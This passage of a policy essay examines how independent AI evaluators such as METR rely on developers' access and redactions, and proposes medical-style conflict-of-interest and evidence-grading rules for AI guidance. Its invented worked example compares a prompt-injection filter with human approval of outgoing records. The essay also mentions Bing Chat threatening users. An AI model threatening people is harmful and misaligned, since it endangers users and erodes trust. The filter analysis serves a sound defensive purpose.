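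The public evidence for this is mainly a score that combines many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so these figures alone are consistent with almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling of the rate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made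 METR's work harder to check.

METR still used its access to criticise the company. In August Anthropic had said in a risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

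That was the second such criticism in six months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because later evidence from outside the report supported that conclusion.

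These reviews are decent evidence that METR doesn't simply endorse what Anthropic writes. Both times, though, METR agreed that the danger was low, which may well have been right, so the reviews are weaker evidence of how it would behave in a serious dispute.

Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

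### What evaluators accept in return for access

METR relies on donations and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for evaluations and its own research.

Donors can have interests too. Some of METR's donors probably give because they fear an AI catastrophe, and they might give less if METR kept finding nothing to worry about. That would push METR towards alarm, while money from a developer would push it the other way.

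Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues instead for fair compensation, as in larger and better-established industries, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The argument has some merit, since a field that depends on philanthropy may be too small to do the work needed. But evaluators who are paid again have reason to worry about losing the next contract.

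Refusing the developer's money removes only one kind of dependence. METR still needs the developer's permission for access, and has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. One member of METR's team reviewing Anthropic had received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, which is more than many medical panels do.

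Publication terms have improved, at least on paper. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. It removed nothing. In October it announced new terms, which Dmytro Sizov (2026) described for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. (METR's November assessment describes a broader right to redact anything non-public, perhaps because that work had started in August.)

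The review under the harsher terms was published in full, while Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from the later one. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal risk report and had little confidential information to reveal. A review may have few redactions because the evaluator saw very little.

Other developers have similar powers. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and then had a say in how non-public evidence was used, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed three kinds of material missing from the public report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the conclusions. The list is useful, but readers have to take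 his word that the conclusions were unaffected.

### Standards for independence

Several groups have proposed rules for evaluators, mostly borrowed from financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the company under audit, and a waiting period for people who move between auditor and client. The waiting period would have applied to the METR team member if they had accepted the job.

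The same paper describes AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the developer. METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Careers* page, so evaluators, like security vendors, help write the standards for their own trade.

The conditions of access matter at least as much as the money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a contract that settles access, information handling, independence and legal protection before the work begins, partly so that a developer can't restrict access once a review has started. Such a contract could have protected the check on computing power.

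Developers have adopted some of this voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and mentions that signatories of September's White House accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. These commitments are reasonable, but the company being evaluated still chooses its evaluators.

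### Would there be any evidence without the companies?

The obvious defence of relying on such evidence is that evaluators have to accept a developer's terms or see nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions in METR's assessment but concluded that "if this is what it takes to get the report then so be it". This is a strong argument. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed much, apart from a single jump. The unreleased models' scores made that hard to believe, and only Anthropic could supply them.

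The reply is weaker as a defence of any particular redaction. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thinks readers should have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but not that it made the right call on a difficult scientific question. Published evidence also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. METR's assessment six weeks later fell well short of this standard, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

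Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If the details would help other developers go faster, publishing them could worsen the problem under study. But the same details would presumably help Anthropic's competitors, so the company has both safety and commercial reasons to redact them, and an outsider can't tell which it acted on.

Governments can demand evidence rather than rely on developers' cooperation, as the FDA does with drug trials. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions but urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. Outsiders can also test released models without an invitation. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) warns that researchers who do so risk losing access or facing legal threats, and cites calls for a legal safe harbour to protect them.

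Rules can also discourage secrecy. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the law require companies to share what evaluators need, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid finding, so that no company can pass by withholding information. When the check on computing power was dropped, METR could only report that the check didn't happen. Under the proposed rule, Anthropic would have received a published finding that nobody outside the company could confirm how it divided its resources.

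## Can AI guidance adopt medicine's rules?

Bodies that write AI guidance could already adopt most of medicine's rules for panel members, such as publishing the employers of those who vote and appointing chairs without commercial ties. They could also rate the quality of their evidence, but for many AI risks an honest rating would be low or very low.

### What the rules need

Drug trials count outcomes such as deaths, which doctors record in much the same way everywhere. AI security has no comparable count, because vulnerability databases tend to miss prompt injection and companies keep many of their attack records private.

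AI products also change quickly. Warfarin is the same drug it was when researchers tested it, but a developer may replace a model within months, and attackers adapt to each new defence. Bacteria also adapt to antibiotics, but resistance usually takes years to spread, while an attacker can reword a prompt in minutes.

AI security has one advantage over medicine in that a security team can run thousands of attacks against a test system in a day without endangering a patient. The team can also randomly choose which messages pass through a filter. Much of the missing evidence would therefore be fairly cheap to produce.

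Time is a bigger obstacle for formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and report that standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) take 18 to 36 months to develop. The two propose leaving detailed test methods to faster bodies, such as business consortia and government AI institutes, and having traditional standards organisations focus on well-understood problems. But these faster bodies also work more closely with AI companies. A panel could avoid that closeness and still save time by revising one recommendation at a time, as CHEST did when it updated only part of its blood-clot guideline.

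### Where AI experts work and who funds them

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. In 2019, 68 percent worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001. They counted everyone outside higher education as industry, including hospital staff, so the share working for AI companies was lower. Universities can't match industry pay. In 2021, the top 1 percent earned about $1.9 million in industry and $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Three years after moving to industry, researchers published about 64 percent fewer papers than those who moved between universities, so less of what they learn reaches outsiders.

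A panel that needs independent experts to judge published AI research has plenty of candidates, more than these figures suggest. Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, 63 percent went to industry and 32 percent to academia, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). But academics wrote 68 percent of that year's AI publications worldwide, and industry only 11.5 percent.

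It will find fewer who know how the newest models work. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025 to industry alone, and developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. An academic could judge a filter test well and still need a developer to explain what the model does with the filtered text. But knowing a product well doesn't make someone a good judge of the evidence about it. A nonprofit policy manager interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found it "very problematic" that people trust the labs simply because they have the best scientists.

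Academics can have company ties as well. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs have become more common among academic AI researchers since 2017, and their data leave out most consulting fees. There is no figure for AI guidance comparable to medicine's 45 percent, but the kinds of ties often differ. A doctor can stop giving paid lectures before joining a panel, whereas an engineer at an AI developer would have to resign. Rules that tell experts to end their ties will therefore achieve less in AI, and panels will have to rely more on letting people with ties advise without taking part in decisions.

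Most acknowledged funding for AI research comes from outside industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded 10 percent of them and public or nonprofit bodies funded 51 percent, while the rest acknowledged no funding. The 10 percent is a lower bound, since company employees may not think to acknowledge their salaries as funding. In AI safety, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups and will want a return. Public funders therefore exist, but they mostly pay for research, and guidance panels also need funding.

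### An illustration: should a company buy a filter?

This example and its figures are invented. A panel has to advise companies whose AI assistant reads incoming email, looks up customer records and sends replies. The panel asks whether a commercial filter reduces leaks of customer data, compared with having no filter or with requiring a person's approval before any record leaves the company. Asking how serious prompt injection is would be too vague. The panel treats leaks as the critical outcome, and legitimate emails blocked by mistake as an important one.

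The chair is a university statistician with no ties to companies that sell AI models, filters or access controls. The other voters are academics, security managers at organisations that use such assistants, and a consumer representative. One reason to include the consumer representative is that the security managers have an interest in advice that is cheap to follow. Vendors and developers submit their tests and answer questions, but they don't vote. They also don't help write the evidence summary, given the results of Loewenstein's lawsuit experiments.

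The panel collects five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Invented finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two vendors' tests on a public set of attacks | The filter stops 80 percent | The vendors ran the tests, and attackers know the set |
| An independent test with attackers who adapt | The filter stops 30 percent | One small test |
| Public incident records | Few recorded leaks | Many attacks never reach the records |
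| A practitioners' vote | Prompt injection is the top risk | The vote did not ask whether filters work |
| A trial that randomly sent one company's emails through the filter | The filter blocks 0.5 percent of legitimate emails | Only one company |

The panel starts its certainty rating for leaks at high because the testers compared the same attacks with and without the filter. It then lowers the rating to very low because the results conflict, laboratory attacks differ from real leaks, and the independent test was small. For blocked emails, the panel lowers the rating only one level, to moderate, because the evidence comes from a single company.

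Suppose a typical company receives 100,000 emails a month, 20 of them contain an attack, and the assistant obeys one attack in ten. Without a filter, two attacks succeed each month. The filter would prevent 1.6 of them by the vendors' figure or 0.6 by the independent one. It would also block about 500 legitimate emails, or roughly 300 to 800 for each successful attack prevented. If approval were required, a record could leak only if the person checking it missed the problem, though the assistant could still obey an attack.

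The panel therefore recommends that companies require approval before the assistant sends out customer records. It makes this a strong recommendation despite low-certainty evidence because a company can easily drop the requirement if it proves unnecessary. The panel also makes a conditional recommendation, with very low certainty, to use a filter only if a company can't require approval or faces unusually many attacks.

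A vendor-led list could rank prompt injection first and name filters among the defences. A filter vendor could then truthfully advertise that its product addresses the top risk and stops 80 percent of known attacks. Readers of the panel's advice would also see the 30 percent figure, the blocked emails and the cheaper alternative.

The practical advice might not differ much. OWASP also advises organisations, in its 2026 list, to limit what a model can do, and RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) argues that such limits are worthwhile whether prompt injection ranks first or twelfth. The panel's advice is easier to challenge, though, because the panel states its assumptions. A bank that receives 2,000 attacks a month instead of 20 could redo the calculation and find that the filter would prevent between 60 and 160 successful attacks for the same 500 blocked emails.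 That bank might sensibly buy the filter.

### Does asking for evidence cause delay?

All this takes time, and companies may benefit from the delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to postpone regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

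They also argue that the existing evidence is distorted. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

One example from Casper and colleagues is a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Five of its 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded technology companies. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. The ties don't make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone who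 asks for evidence is on industry's side.

Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with their systems. But they consider it a reason to hurry with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register advanced models, report incidents and commission outside risk assessments. Such rules would give panels some of the records they now lack. Casper and colleagues say the cost of unnecessary paperwork would be negligible compared with the risks, though they don't estimate it.

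GRADE partly answers the objection because it lets a panel give advice on very low certainty evidence if the panel discloses that, so the panel in the example did not have to wait for better tests. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that forbids advice until there is good evidence, but much weaker against a rule that requires honest labels of certainty.

Certainty labels could still slow regulation down. A company that opposes a rule can quote "very low certainty" to a legislator and leave out the reasons for acting anyway. GRADE also usually makes advice conditional when the evidence is weak, and a regulator can hardly enforce advice that many sensible organisations would decline. GRADE's exception for possible catastrophes would be of limited help, because people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about which catastrophes are plausible. The choice of panel members would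 therefore matter a great deal.

### What each remedy would cost

Bodies that issue AI guidance don't have to adopt medicine's rules as a package, and some of the rules are much cheaper than others:

| Measure | Main cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing voters' employers | A survey question and a web page | People may leave out other ties |
| A chair without conflicts | One or two people's time | The chair must know enough to question experts |
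| Recusal | Fewer votes on each question | Someone has to check the declarations |
| Public funding | Salaries and travel every year | Newcomers need long training |
| Pooled sponsor money | Sponsors give up control over how it is spent | Sponsors may share an interest |

**Published affiliations.** *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough disclosure of commercial interests in AI security. The paper sets out an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which tests AI systems for developers and governments. The disclosure statement names the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, including specifications for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also says that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop. The experts ranked red-teaming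 specifications second for cost-effectiveness, and the disclosure lets readers take Irregular's role into account when they see that ranking.

RAND, a research organisation that employs several of the other authors, gave the statement to reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations and asked them whether the method could have favoured the conflicted authors. Gekker and colleagues say research shows that telling reviewers about conflicts sharpens their scrutiny, but doing so made no difference in the experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. RAND's specific questions may work better than a declaration alone. However, the statement doesn't discuss which recommendations suit the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, which employs another author.

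Voluntary declarations can miss many conflicts of interest. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the papers it examined had discernible industry ties, but only one in five indicated any. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) proposes that journals ask authors and reviewers about conflicts several times, audit past papers, and penalise people who hide conflicts, retracting their work if necessary. OWASP could start by asking its voters where they work.

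**Chairs without conflicts.** Even a large panel needs only one or two such people, and the EU put 13 outside experts in charge of writing its code for general-purpose models. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants the NeurIPS conference to organise something larger, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel has a conflict-of-interest policy, several rounds of outside review and standard terms for uncertainty. (Bommasani was also the first author of the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, but not one of the five with undisclosed ties.)

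Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and expects it to manage this much as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. That seems optimistic, because a conference can give a paper to another reviewer more easily than it can replace its sponsors.

Waratek proposed something close to recusal for OWASP's leaders in 2017, and the European Commission rejected a no-conflict rule for the AI standards committee. In a small vote, recusal also makes the result less precise. If 15 of OWASP's 29 or so voters had to sit out the question on prompt injection, the result's uncertainty interval would be roughly 1.4 times as wide. OWASP could instead publish two rankings, one from all voters and one from those without a relevant interest. That would take almost no extra work and exclude nobody. Two rankings wouldn't work for a body that decides by agreement, as the climate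 panel does, because conflicted members could still shape the discussion, a problem the chest physicians had.

**Public funding.** The European Commission says its grants for work on standards average €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. Small Business Standards gets €1.65 million. These sums cover standards of every kind, not just AI. Assuming one specialist costs €100,000 a year, the unions' grant pays for fewer than four people.

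One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that well-paid people from large technology companies spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. A one-year grant would therefore run out before a newcomer could contribute much, which supports the interviewees' call for small, continuing grants.

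NIST has tried a less demanding approach with its "zero drafts", early texts that the wider public can comment on before a standards body takes them up. Some civil society participants doubted that they would have real influence without full membership. But full membership can slow the work, because people who attend irregularly reopen questions that others had almost settled.

**Pooled sponsor money.** AI developers already support a shared fund for safety research, the AI Safety Fund, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The fund was among the supporters that together promised the research group FAR.AI more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A group with several funders is less likely to collapse if one leaves. But developers that pay into the same fund may all want it to avoid the same questions,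 so people without ties to them should choose what it funds.

OWASP could use such a fund to pay for independent evidence reviews. Even if 11 sponsors paid the highest Gold rate, the money would cover only about one complex systematic review a year at 2008 medical prices. Some sponsors would probably pay less if they got no publicity, so the fund might also need public money.
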